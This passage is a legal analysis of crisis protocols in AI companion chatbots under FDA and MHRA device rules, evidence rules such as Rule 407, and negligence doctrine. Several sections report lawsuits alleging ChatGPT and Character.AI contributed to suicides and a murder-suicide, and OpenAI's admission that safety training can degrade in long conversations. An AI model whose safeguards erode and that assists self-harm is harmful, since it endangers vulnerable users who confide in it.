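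It is unclear whether the five disqualifying features apply to chatbots. Taken literally, the ban on references to specific diseases contradicts the FDA's own example of an app that may help people live well with anxiety. At the town hall, Deoras presented the five features as limits on products with non-invasive sensors, such as smartwatches, and said the products allowed to mention diseases do not use such sensors. The written guidance lists the features right after a passage about sensors, but the sentence introducing the list refers only to "products". Deoras described the permission to send notices more broadly, as covering products with or without sensors.

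On that reading, a companion app that depends only on text could use the permission without being subject to the list. A careful lawyer would not advise a company to rely on the most favourable reading of a question-and-answer session. But it would also be an overstatement to cite the ban on clinical prompts as though the FDA had written it with chatbots in mind.

### One crisis message, worded three ways

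Suppose a user has written to the companion app on several nights about wanting to be dead. A clinical version of the app's message might read: "Your messages show signs of severe depression and a high risk of suicide. You need an urgent psychiatric assessment." This treats the user's messages as symptoms of a named illness, which amounts to a diagnosis, and tells the user to take a specific clinical action. It would fail on almost any reading of the guidance, and it is probably what the lawyer imagines when the engineers propose clinical escalation.

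The company could instead imitate Deoras's notice about heart rate: "You've sounded much lower than usual this week. Talking to a doctor or therapist may be helpful." The message mentions no disease or clinical threshold, and it compares the user's mood only with what is normal for that user. It seems to meet all four conditions, although it might not meet the last one if the app sent it every evening to monitor a depressed user. But it's a poor crisis message, because somebody who may be in danger tonight needs more than a suggestion that an appointment might help.

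A third version would give the helpline number: "If you are thinking about killing yourself, you can call or text 988 now and talk to someone." This is the most useful of the three in an emergency and the hardest to classify. Suicide is an act, not a disease, though a cautious reader might call suicidal thoughts a clinical condition. The message recommends an immediate step, but calling a crisis line is not obviously a clinical action, since the person who answers may not be a clinician. The message also makes no finding about the user, because the word "if" leaves users to decide whether it applies to them, and the company could show the same words to everybody.

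The helpline message probably does not make the software a medical device, even when a detector triggers it, because Deoras accepted that a clinical threshold may trigger a notice. The guidance does not settle the point. Its closest example is a food diary that alerts the user, a health care provider or a family member to unhealthy eating, which the FDA says is not a device function. Alerting another person therefore does not by itself make software a medical device, but the example concerns diet and weight, where a mistaken alert matters much less.

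### Where the American policy runs out

The FDA's permission to send notices depends on "outputs" that fall outside "ranges", and this language suits a heart-rate monitor much better than a chatbot. Most people would agree that some heart rates are ordinary and others are worrying, but a chatbot produces conversation. If its "output" is the detector's hidden score, somebody has to decide what range of suicidal feeling is appropriate for general wellness. Perhaps any clear statement of wanting to die is outside the range, so the FDA permits a notice. The lawyer could argue just as coherently that scoring people for suicide risk was never a wellness function, so the permission doesn't cover it.

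The Congressional Research Service notes that the updated guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, and that questions remain about generative AI in particular. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the meeting raised questions about how to distinguish between wellness products, low-risk devices that the FDA leaves alone, and the higher-risk devices on which it focuses. The committee can only advise the FDA, and the guidance that the agency issued two months later was mainly about wearable sensors.

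The policy also covers only low-risk products. A product fails this test if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain, but software that holds long, intimate conversations with suicidal people could plausibly endanger them too. The agency also tells companies to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it has authorised a small number of digital mental health devices.

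If the FDA did apply the test that way, the lawyer's advice would backfire. A companion app is more dangerous without a crisis protocol than with a good one, so removing the protocol to keep the app's regulatory status would leave users less protected and weaken the company's claim to be low risk.

The Congressional Research Service also describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which the FDA plans to choose some digital health devices for a government payment programme and not enforce certain requirements while their makers collect data on real-world use. The FDA may learn something about risk from TEMPO, but the pilot is for makers who accept that their products are devices, and the companion app's maker denies that its product is one.

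A company that does not want to wait can send a "Pre-Submission" to the FDA division likely to be responsible for its product, as Deoras recommended for companies with questions about the guidance. The lawyer may not like drawing the agency's attention to the app. But the admission argument rests on a prediction about how the FDA would react to a crisis protocol, and the company can test that prediction by asking before it decides to leave the protocol out. A company with young users has another reason to ask, because Deoras said that makers should consider who the intended users are when deciding whether a purpose counts as general wellness.

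### Britain's two questions

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised in July 2026, software is a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose and sufficient functionality.

Functionality here means what the software does with information. It is low if the software only stores information, passes it on without changing or prioritising it, shows fixed content the user has chosen, or does a calculation users can easily check. It is high if the software personalises its output, runs an algorithm users cannot easily check, or uses AI. The MHRA discusses more than two dozen examples, several of them in pairs that differ by a safety feature.

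| Product | What the software does | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-support forum | Saves posts and shows them to other users unchanged | Low |
| Peer-support forum with risk screening | Checks every post and holds back riskier ones for a human coach | High |
| Messaging with a human coach | Passes on every message without prioritising any | Low |
| Human coach with risk assessment | Gives the coach a list of users whose answers suggest high risk | High |
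| AI coach, companion or therapist | Writes a personal reply to each message | High |

The best support for the admission argument from either country's device rules is the example of a forum for people with depression. The forum has a medical purpose, but it is not a medical device because its software only displays what people write. Suppose the operator then adds an algorithm that checks each post for signs of risk, publishes the safe ones automatically and sends the rest to a coach, who decides whether to publish them and whether the author needs extra support. The forum's purpose has not changed, but it now also has high functionality, so a lawyer would be right to warn the operator that it is likely to be a medical device.

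The operator could still give users some protection without the algorithm. A helpline number at the top of every page is fixed content and would keep the functionality low, as would paying people to read all the posts, if the operator could afford it. Automated judgment about individual users changes the forum's status, so the operator has to weigh the cost of regulation against the number of warning signs it would miss without the algorithm.

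The companion app's maker faces a different choice, because a program that writes its own replies already has high functionality. In another of the MHRA's examples, even a sign-in form has high functionality if a generative AI chatbot asks the questions. Adding or removing a crisis detector can't change the companion app's functionality level, so whether the app is a medical device depends only on whether it has a medical purpose. The same was true of Ash, the chatbot that Slingshot withdrew from Britain.

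### When a safeguard suggests a medical purpose

Under the MHRA's test, software with a medical purpose must perform a clinical task and target clinical conditions or symptoms. Tracking mental performance in sport counts as monitoring, but an app that does this has no medical purpose because it does not target an illness. An app that tracks anxiety levels meets both requirements.

A crisis detector fits this test worryingly well. The MHRA's examples of clinical tasks include software that "risk assesses", "screens" or "detects, flags, alarms", and its examples of clinical targets include predicting the risk of a relapse or a crisis. Nothing in the American guidance describes the engineers' proposal as closely, and the companion app's lawyer could reasonably show them these lists.

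The engineers would point out that the MHRA describes its lists as only examples of what the law is likely to cover, and asks developers to follow the spirit of the guidance. The underlying question is whether the software is part of the broad process of managing mental ill health. The engineers would also argue that recognising that a user has written "I want to die" and showing a phone number is much less than predicting a crisis. The MHRA's example of prediction is software that monitors how somebody uses a phone and raises an alarm when the pattern suggests a coming relapse. But a detector that builds up a picture of a user over weeks would be closer to that example, and it would be harder to argue that it merely responds to what people say.

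The MHRA also explains how it infers a purpose that a company has not declared. Its guidance describes a product whose website promises only better wellbeing. But the maker suggests on social media that the product reduces the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The MHRA would infer a medical purpose. The maker could then either comply with device law or remove the suggestions and make sure that nobody recommends or uses the product for a medical purpose.

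The second option is demanding and creates a difficulty for the lawyer. A company that wants to stay outside device law in Britain is supposed to prevent people from using its app as treatment, and directing those users to a clinician is one of the few practical ways to do so. On this view, clinical escalation is evidence that the company is trying to keep the app within its declared purpose.

According to the MHRA, the same screening can be evidence for or against a medical purpose. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, including poor sleep, low mood and thoughts of being better off dead. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 27, and a score of 20 or more means severe depression. The MHRA considers it one sign of a medical purpose when a product includes a measure such as the PHQ-9 and lets people continue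 to use the product whatever their score.

A company might say its app is only for people with everyday low mood. But if the app gives somebody the PHQ-9, finds a score of 24 and carries on as before, the company has measured a severe illness and decided that the app is suitable for someone who has it. It can no longer convincingly claim that the app is only for people who are well. The MHRA accepts that a PHQ-9 can have low functionality if users can easily check the score, but the questionnaire still counts towards a medical purpose.

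The MHRA's condition about who may continue implies but does not state that an app that used the questionnaire to send people with high scores elsewhere would have a better claim to be a wellbeing product than one that kept them. If the same logic applies to a crisis protocol, the companion app's lawyer should worry less about the app detecting a suicidal user than about what it does next. An app that shows a helpline and then resumes an intimate discussion of the user's despair looks more like treatment than one that stops and hands the user over to a person.

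Cutting off a conversation may be the clearest way to show that the app is not therapy, but it may also be cruel to somebody who has just asked for help. A company could try to reduce the harm by having the app support the user until a human responds, but a regulator might see that support as part of managing the crisis. The design that looks best to a regulator may therefore not be the safest for the user, and the guidance doesn't resolve this conflict.

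If the app does have a medical purpose, the cost of compliance depends partly on where in the United Kingdom it is sold. Under the rules for Great Britain, many mental health products fall into Class I, the lowest risk class, and their makers can certify the products themselves and register with the MHRA. Software that in effect diagnoses people falls into Class IIa, which requires approval from an outside body. Northern Ireland follows European Union rules, under which almost all mental health software that counts as a device is at least Class IIa. Many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, so the MHRA warns that a device sold through them has to satisfy both sets of rules. A companion app would therefore probably need the more expensive approval even if nearly all its users lived in England.

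### The Airlock workshop

The MHRA runs a test programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through difficult products together. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on how to define what an AI product is for, with delegates from industry, medicine, universities and regulators. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views and states that it is not MHRA policy.

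The delegates thought that whether a product based on a large language model is a device should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. In their view, a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" could not settle the question, whatever its effect in a lawsuit. They did not think a chatbot gives medical advice when it tells users they "may have" a disease, but they thought it does when it tells users they have one. The FDA's conditions would not allow a notice to name the disease in either case, so a message that seemed acceptable to the delegates could still cause regulatory trouble in the United States.

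The delegates preferred technical guardrails, meaning limits built into the software to stop people from using it beyond its purpose. Among other things, they suggested restricting a product to certain uses, switching off diagnostic answers in non-clinical tools, and "prompting users to seek professional advice when high-risk inputs are detected". This last suggestion is clinical escalation triggered by a detector. The companion app's lawyer thinks it would make the product medical, but the delegates recommended it to keep a product from drifting into medical use. Their opinion doesn't bind the MHRA, but it suggests that not everyone who works with device law shares the lawyer's instinct.

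Word choice could still cause problems. The delegates identified verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose in a description of what a product is for, including "assess", "evaluate" and "screen". An engineer might write that the app "screens users for suicide risk", but "shows a helpline number when a user mentions suicide" describes much the same feature without such a verb and is arguably more accurate. The delegates also stressed that single words do not decide the matter, so better phrasing would not change the classification of a feature that really did assess patients.

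The workshop examined a real wellness product, an AI health coach called Nu from the digital health care provider Numan. Nu works alongside a conversation and monitoring system called Aegis. Numan wanted to know when new features would turn Nu into a medical device, and the workshop considered a feature that would give users a personal explanation of their blood test results. The delegates thought Nu would come close to being a medical device when it began to interpret an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or when Numan claimed that it could.

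In the report, nobody says that Aegis had already taken Nu across that boundary. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, since the discussion was about blood tests and the report does not explain what Aegis monitors. But it fits the delegates' general view that a product becomes medical because of what it tells people about their own health, and that monitoring a conversation for safety is part of responsible design.

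The delegates also proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker of a product close to the boundary would explain why it is not a medical device and how its guardrails stop it from becoming one. The companion app's maker could explain that the crisis protocol exists because some users will be in danger, that it makes no diagnosis, and that it directs people to help outside the app. The MHRA would not enforce such statements, because the products would not be devices. A company could still publish one, but it would need to make sure that its advertising and the app's behaviour did not contradict it.

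## Whether a court may hear about the safeguard

The companion app's lawyer fears juries as well as regulators, and American courts have dealt with a version of that fear since the nineteenth century. *Subsequent Remedial Contractual Measures* (Sheppard, 2022) describes an 1892 case in which a falling pulley hit someone at a sawmill. The injured person sued the operator and wanted to tell the jury that the operator had since altered the machinery to stop pulleys from falling. The US Supreme Court did not allow this, holding that a defendant who takes precautions after an accident does not admit "responsibility for the past".

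Lawyers call a safety change made after an injury a subsequent remedial measure, and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs such measures in federal court. The rule could protect a chatbot company that adds a crisis protocol after a death, but it gives much less protection to a company that adds the protocol early enough to prevent the death.

### What Rule 407 keeps out

The current text, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, applies to measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff cannot use evidence of such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as impeachment, which means undermining a witness's testimony. The judge may also admit it to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions, but only if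 the defendant disputes them.

The drafting committee gave two reasons for *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) in a note printed with it. The first is that a repair is not really an admission, because a company might make the same repair after a pure accident or after someone was hurt through their own fault. The committee thought this reason too weak to justify the rule by itself, since the company's fault could still explain the repair. It found the second reason stronger, which is that courts should not discourage people from making things safer.

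A company can limit the exceptions by conceding the point in dispute. Suppose the companion app launches without a crisis protocol, a user dies, and the company then adds one. If the company tells the jury that nobody could have built a reliable detector, the family can point to the one the company later built. But if the company concedes that a detector was feasible, the family can't use the new one to prove it. The committee expected defendants to make such concessions. A company may therefore make a narrow admission in court to keep out evidence that a jury might treat as a much broader one.

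The impeachment exception is also narrow. 600Camp's *No Mumbo-Jumbo About the Bumbo* (2015) describes a lawsuit over a baby seat in which the plaintiffs wanted the jury to see instructions from the maker's website. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude them because the plaintiffs were trying to prove a design defect "under the guise" of impeachment. Even when an exception applies, Rule 403 lets the judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

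But the companion app's engineers want to build their protocol before anyone is hurt. The committee's note on a 1997 amendment confirms that Rule 407 covers only changes made after the injury. If a user dies a year after the protocol goes live, the company cannot use the rule to keep evidence of the protocol from the jury. This seems to support the lawyer, since the rule protects a company that waits for a death before acting but not a more careful one.

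But the more careful company would usually want the jury to hear about its protocol, which is good evidence that it took the danger seriously. If a company had instead rejected the protocol, its engineers' written proposal would date from before the death, so Rule 407 would not exclude it. The hearsay rule probably would not either, because the proposal is a statement by employees about their work. The family could use it to show that the company knew of the danger and had a remedy available. A jury may well be harsher on a company that rejected a detector than on one whose detector sometimes failed.

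### Using a safeguard to prove what the product is

Rule 407's list of forbidden uses does not include proving what kind of product something is. A family's attorney could offer the new crisis protocol only to show that the app was a mental health service, not that it was defective. The rule's permitted purposes are examples, so a judge could add this one. The committee's original note also names "existence of duty" as a permitted purpose, and a company's duties may depend on the kind of service it provides.

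The employment case *Novick v. Shipcom Wireless* is a fairly close comparison. In it, Jolly (2020) explained why a federal appeals court let jurors hear that a company had reclassified some of its staff. Shipcom had treated its trainers as exempt from overtime pay. After an internal audit, it decided that they were not exempt and gave two of them back pay. In the lawsuit that followed, employees offered the audit and the reclassification as evidence that they had been misclassified all along.

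The court held that Rule 407 excluded neither the audit nor the reclassification. An audit prevents no harm by itself, so it was not a remedial measure. Federal law already required Shipcom to pay overtime to anyone who qualified, so the court thought that excluding evidence of the reclassification would do nothing to encourage employers to classify their staff correctly.

The companion app's lawyer could cite *Novick* as a case in which jurors learned of a later change and could infer a legal category from it. But Shipcom had examined the trainers' jobs and decided which category they belonged in, which was the question before the jury. Engineers who add a suicide detector don't decide whether their app is therapy. They are also voluntarily doing what Rule 407 is meant to encourage. In a state that requires crisis protocols, adding them is no longer voluntary, so a court following *Novick*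 might see no policy reason to exclude the evidence. However, a feature required by law is very weak evidence of what the company thinks its product is.

The evidence in *Novick* also did not determine the verdict. The trial judge told the employees not to call the audit "de facto evidence of a misclassification". The auditors had concluded that one of the four employees, a technical support engineer, was exempt, but the jury disagreed.

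Another federal appeals court took a view more helpful to companies in *Pastor v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* State Farm had rewritten an insurance clause to say explicitly that a "day" meant 24 hours. A policyholder argued that the revision confirmed her different reading of the old clause. The court replied, "Obviously it is not a confession," and added that using the revision this way at trial would violate Rule 407 because it would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts.

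The reasoning applies easily to disclaimers. If a company adds "not a therapist" to its terms after a lawsuit, a plaintiff should not be able to argue that the app must have been a therapist before. The reasoning applies less easily to a detector, which changes what the software does without clarifying anything. Federal courts also disagree about the contract cases themselves. Sheppard reports that most appeals courts to consider the point apply Rule 407 to revised contracts, while a minority think the rule is about injuries and does not apply to contract disputes.

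None of these decisions settles whether a plaintiff can use a chatbot's safeguard to prove what the chatbot is. The answer may depend on why the category matters to the case. A family might want to call the app therapy only so that the jury will hold its maker to a therapist's standard of care. The protocol would then be indirect evidence of negligence, and a judge might object as the court did in the baby seat case. A state suing over unlicensed practice would have a better argument, because its whole case depends on the category. If nobody has been hurt, Rule 407 would also seem not to apply, because it covers only measures taken after an injury.

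### California's narrower rule

The ChatGPT cases coordinated in San Francisco are in state court, and California has its own rules of evidence. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which a couple allege that ChatGPT helped their 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. The litigation was still under way on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

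Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Unlike Rule 407, it does not mention product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (Mosk, 1974), the California Supreme Court concluded that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability claims.

The plaintiff in *Ault* was a passenger in a Scout vehicle that left a canyon road and fell 500 feet. He blamed the accident on metal fatigue in the aluminium gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer began making the gear box from malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded him $700,000. Mosk reasoned that a plaintiff in a strict liability case must prove a defect but not fault, so the evidence did not bear on "culpable conduct".

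Mosk also considered whether admitting the evidence would discourage safety improvements. He accepted that a landowner might put off repairing a staircase for fear that the repair would be used as evidence. But he thought it unrealistic that a company making tens of thousands of units would risk many more lawsuits and bad publicity by leaving a product unimproved to keep evidence out of one case. The companion app's lawyer is recommending almost exactly the course Mosk considered unrealistic.

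OpenAI's behaviour fits Mosk's prediction. It kept adding safeguards while the California cases were pending. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it promised a feature that would let adults choose someone to be told when they may need support. But the company also faced pressure from regulators and the press, so its behaviour does not prove that the evidence rule made no difference. A small company with one product and little money for lawyers might be more cautious about adding safeguards.

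Justice Clark, the lone dissenter in *Ault*, thought "culpable" covered any breach of a legal duty, including the duty not to sell a defective product. He also doubted that a design change proves much. Carmakers change hundreds of things in a new model each year, often to cut costs or increase sales, and it would be absurd to treat each change as an admission of a defect. A jury that hears about only one change may give it far too much weight. The argument suits software companies, which revise their products constantly, although a company would find it hard to argue that adding a suicide helpline was a cosmetic change.

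The 1997 amendment took federal law the other way by adding product defects to the list in Rule 407. According to Lexplug, a federal appeals court held in *Flaminio v. Honda* that Rule 407 applies to strict liability claims in federal court even where state law would admit the evidence. What a jury hears can therefore depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

Two lawsuits over the same deaths illustrate the difference. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, while the representative of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*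 (2026) adds that a judge refused in April to pause the federal case.

Two months after the deaths, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced a model update that had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. In state court, the executor could offer the update as evidence that the earlier model was defective. In federal court, Soelberg's estate probably could not use it for that purpose. The estate could use it to prove that a safer model was feasible, but only if OpenAI disputed that.

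*Ault* applies only to strict liability claims. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, those claims may fail, and section 1151 would keep the update out of the remaining negligence claims. If both kinds of claim go to trial, the judge can tell jurors to consider the update for strict liability and ignore it for negligence, but that instruction is hard to follow.

### The feature and the words that announce it

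Companies usually announce new safeguards, and an opponent may offer the announcement as evidence. The hearsay rule does not exclude a company's blog post offered this way, because it is a party admission. California has an equivalent rule. But Rule 407 still applies, because it restricts evidence of a safety measure in any form. A judge who excluded evidence of a new crisis protocol would probably also exclude the sentence announcing it.

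A statement about what was wrong with the old version is more likely to be admitted as evidence. Acknowledging a failure does not make any user safer, just as the audit in *Novick* did not result in anyone being paid overtime, so a judge could treat the acknowledgement as an ordinary party admission rather than as part of the remedy.

Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a similar distinction explicitly. It repeats the federal limits on evidence of later safety measures, then adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect. The federal rule has no such clause. Even so, a company may well run a greater risk by explaining why it added a safeguard than by adding it, so the companion app's lawyer could help more by reviewing the blog post than by stopping the engineers from adding the safeguard.

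### Character.AI and OpenAI

The order of events determines which of these objections each company can make.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, a Character.AI user, dies by suicide |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces safety changes the same day |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies by suicide |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI publishes a statement about its safeguards |
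| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |

In October, on the day the lawsuit was filed, Character.AI announced that it had recently added a pop-up directing users to a suicide lifeline when they typed certain phrases. It also promised changes to its models for minors and a revised notice that the AI is not a real person. Rule 407 applies to measures taken after the injury, regardless of when the suit was filed. If the company made these changes after the boy's death, they were subsequent measures, even if it made them before his mother sued.

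Garcia could have offered the pop-up to prove that a crisis protocol was feasible, but Character.AI could have blocked that use by conceding feasibility. She could also have offered the revised notice to prove that users had needed a clearer warning. Because her case was in federal court, Character.AI could have objected that Rule 407 expressly forbids that use. These objections would have mattered at trial, but the settlement made a trial unnecessary.

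Boyko and Vacca's *Who Knew?* examines safety changes that defendants make before they know anyone has been injured. If Character.AI built the pop-up before it learned of the death, Garcia could have argued that fear of her lawsuit could not have discouraged the company from adding it. Some courts exclude evidence of such changes anyway, reasoning that companies also worry about claimants they don't know about.

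OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August, says the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages offer an answer that breaks its own rules. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025).

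The Raines allege that their son talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They could offer the statement to prove that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in conversations like his. They could also cite OpenAI's remark that it had "learned over time" about the problem as evidence that the company knew about it before he died.

OpenAI has no good hearsay objection, but it could object on other grounds. It could point out that it did not mention Adam in the statement or say when it learned of the weakness. It could also argue that the passage is part of an announcement of improvements, since the company goes on to say that it is strengthening the safeguards. A judge might exclude the promise on that ground and still admit the description of the problem.

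Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article urging product liability suits against AI developers, says OpenAI "admitted defects" in the August statement. This is an overstatement, because defectiveness is a legal conclusion and OpenAI did not use the word. An earlier post may cause the company more trouble in some of the other cases. In it, OpenAI wrote that its 4o model, the one Adam used, "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The post identifies a specific model and a specific failure, though not the failure to prevent suicide that the Raines allege.

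The August statement is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT is. OpenAI acknowledged that people use ChatGPT for coaching and emotional support, and that some of them are in serious distress. A plaintiff could use this to prove that the company expected vulnerable users. But the company also said it directs those users to hotlines and professional help, and that it was exploring ways to connect them with certified therapists. It would be odd for OpenAI to explore this if it thought ChatGPT already provided therapy.

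OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. The system also looks for signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm. If it finds any, trained staff review the situation, and they contact the parents by email, text message and phone alert if they see acute distress.

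The Raines could offer the controls as evidence that OpenAI could have warned them about their son, and that ChatGPT was defective because it did not. In federal court, Rule 407 would bar them from using the controls to prove a defect. Their case is in state court, where *Ault* allows that use for strict liability, but section 1151 bars using the controls to prove negligence.

OpenAI launched the controls just over a month after announcing them, which suggests that they were not especially difficult to build. The company could reply that the work had started earlier. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as "already underway" by 2 September. That reply is risky because any plans for parental alerts made before 11 April would not be subsequent measures, so neither Rule 407 nor section 1151 would exclude them from evidence.

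A plaintiff might also argue that employing people to look for distress in teenagers' messages makes ChatGPT resemble a counselling service. OpenAI could answer that the staff do not counsel anyone and that alerts are meant to involve a parent. More plaintiffs could make this argument as time passes. For a teenager harmed in 2026, the controls were already part of the product, so OpenAI could not have evidence of them excluded as a later repair. But that teenager's family would probably care more about why they received no alert than about what alerts imply about the kind of product ChatGPT is.

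## Whether a safeguard creates a duty to carry it out well

American negligence law does not normally require anyone to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who sees a swimmer in trouble can keep walking, but one who swims out, takes hold of the swimmer and lets go halfway back may be liable if the swimmer drowns. The companion app's lawyer fears that a crisis protocol would put the company in the rescuer's position.

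The lawyer's concern has a basis in the well-established doctrine of voluntary undertaking. But a plaintiff has to prove several things to use the doctrine, and showing that a detector exists proves at most the first of them.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Courts usually take the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that has no force until a court adopts it. Section 323, which Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v Braum's Ice Cream* sets out, can be divided into five elements:

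1. The defendant undertook to provide a service to someone, whether or not for payment.
2. The defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect that person.
3. The defendant failed to use reasonable care in providing it.
4. Physical harm resulted.
5. Either the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or the harm happened because the person relied on the service.

Section 324A extends the rule to people other than the recipient of the service. Under the version in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, an injured third person can also succeed by proving that the defendant took over a duty the recipient owed to that person. California has adopted section 324A as its standard for these claims, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. This matters because many of the suits against OpenAI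 are in California.

Kansas courts call the first element, an actual undertaking, a threshold requirement, so a plaintiff who can't prove one never reaches the question of care. In *Roe*, the court held that a state agency owed its duty to investigate reports of child abuse to the public at large, although it could take on a duty to an individual through an affirmative act or agreement. Public bodies get special treatment here, so a chatbot company could not simply borrow the rule. The distinction is still useful, because a company may operate a system that detects signs of danger without having undertaken to protect any particular person.

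Under a New Jersey jury instruction, reproduced in *510c undertaking voluntarily assumed* (2015), a volunteer's responsibility is "only commensurate with the extent" of the undertaking. Someone who offers to drive a sick neighbour to hospital has to drive carefully, but has not agreed to stay during treatment.

The second element would rarely help the companion app's maker, since it could hardly deny that a suicide helpline is there to protect people. The third is less strict than the lawyer implies, because reasonable care does not require success every time. A company could miss a message without having been careless if it had tested its detector on realistic conversations, fixed the failures it found and kept a record of the work.

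Many claims would probably fail on the fifth element, because a poor rescue does not necessarily make anything worse. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at an intersection where a developer had agreed to install traffic signals but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court held that section 324A did not make the developer liable, because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than it already was. A court that reasoned the same way about a detector that missed a message would compare the user's position with that of someone using an app with no detector.

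Reliance on an undertaking can create a duty to carry it out well. In *Beury v. Hicks*, Mrs Hicks testified that she told some tree trimmers she was worried about a tree, and they told her not to worry because someone would check it the following summer if it did not come into leaf. The case went to the jury on the theory that reliance on this undertaking had led to someone's harm. Even if such an assurance does not change the tree's condition, it gives a worried person a reason not to call anyone else.

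### Three versions of the crisis protocol

The simplest protocol is a fixed notice at the foot of every screen saying that users can call or text 988. By showing it, the company undertakes to give people a telephone number, but does not suggest that anyone is reading their messages. Reasonable care means giving the right number for the user's country and checking that it still works. A user who called a dead number and gave up might have a claim, but the duty would probably take little work to meet.

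An automated detector that shows the same number when a user mentions suicide does use software to read the messages, and it will miss some. Suppose the company never advertised the detector and the user did not know about it. That user cannot have relied on it, and if the comparison is with an app that has no detector, the miss did not increase the risk either. The family could prove that the detector was badly made and still lose on the fifth element.

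Plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the detector had led engineers to change something else. For example, they might have let the chatbot talk about suicide more freely because they expected the detector to catch anyone in real danger. If the detector then failed, users would be worse off than with a more restrictive chatbot and no detector. The helpline message could also do harm. Kaveladze and colleagues are concerned that cold referrals may discourage a teenager from asking for help again. This would give a plaintiff some basis for arguing that the message increased the risk, although that would be hard to prove in an individual case.

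Publicity makes a larger difference. A store listing that promises to "watch over your teenager day and night" gives parents a reason to stop checking the phone themselves. The wording of the crisis message also matters. "You can call or text 988 now" leaves the user to make the call, while "Stay here, help is on its way" may persuade a person in danger to wait for help that nobody has sent.

In the most ambitious version, people review the conversations that the detector flags, and the company promises to alert a contact chosen by the user or a parent. ThePrint reports that OpenAI announced alerts to parents after the Raines sued, and these come close to that version. Parents who sign up for such alerts may reasonably check on their child less often. Section 324A covers reliance by "the other or the third person", so the parents' reliance would count even if the teenager had never heard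 of the alerts. A family might also argue, using the alternative route in *Roe*, that the company took over part of the parents' duty to look after the child.

Running this protocol takes much more care than providing a link. The company needs enough reviewers overnight, working contact details, and a limit on how long a flagged conversation may wait. If a school had reduced its own checks because it trusted Alongside, a missed disclosure like the one Common Sense Media found in testing would fit the doctrine well.

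The company can narrow its duty by promising less. It can say that reviewers work only at certain hours, that the detector will miss some messages, and that it may alert a contact but does not guarantee it. Earkick's statement that it would not call the police is a limit of this kind. But the limit has to match what the company tells people elsewhere. Parents who bought the app because the company promised peace of mind in an advertisement will say they relied on that promise, and a jury may believe them despite a sentence in the terms of service.

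The lawyer's advice is therefore reasonable for the third version if the company cannot afford to do it properly. It is much less convincing for the automated detector the engineers proposed, and it makes very little sense for a plain helpline link.

### A duty that comes from a relationship

A company can also owe a duty without having promised anything. Courts recognise some "special relationships" in which one person has to take steps to protect another. The best-known example concerns therapists. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, describes how Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued.

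In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should have recognised, a serious risk that a patient will attack a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose some duty to warn or protect, and another 17 allow but don't require therapists to disclose a threat. In California, a therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the potential victim and the police.

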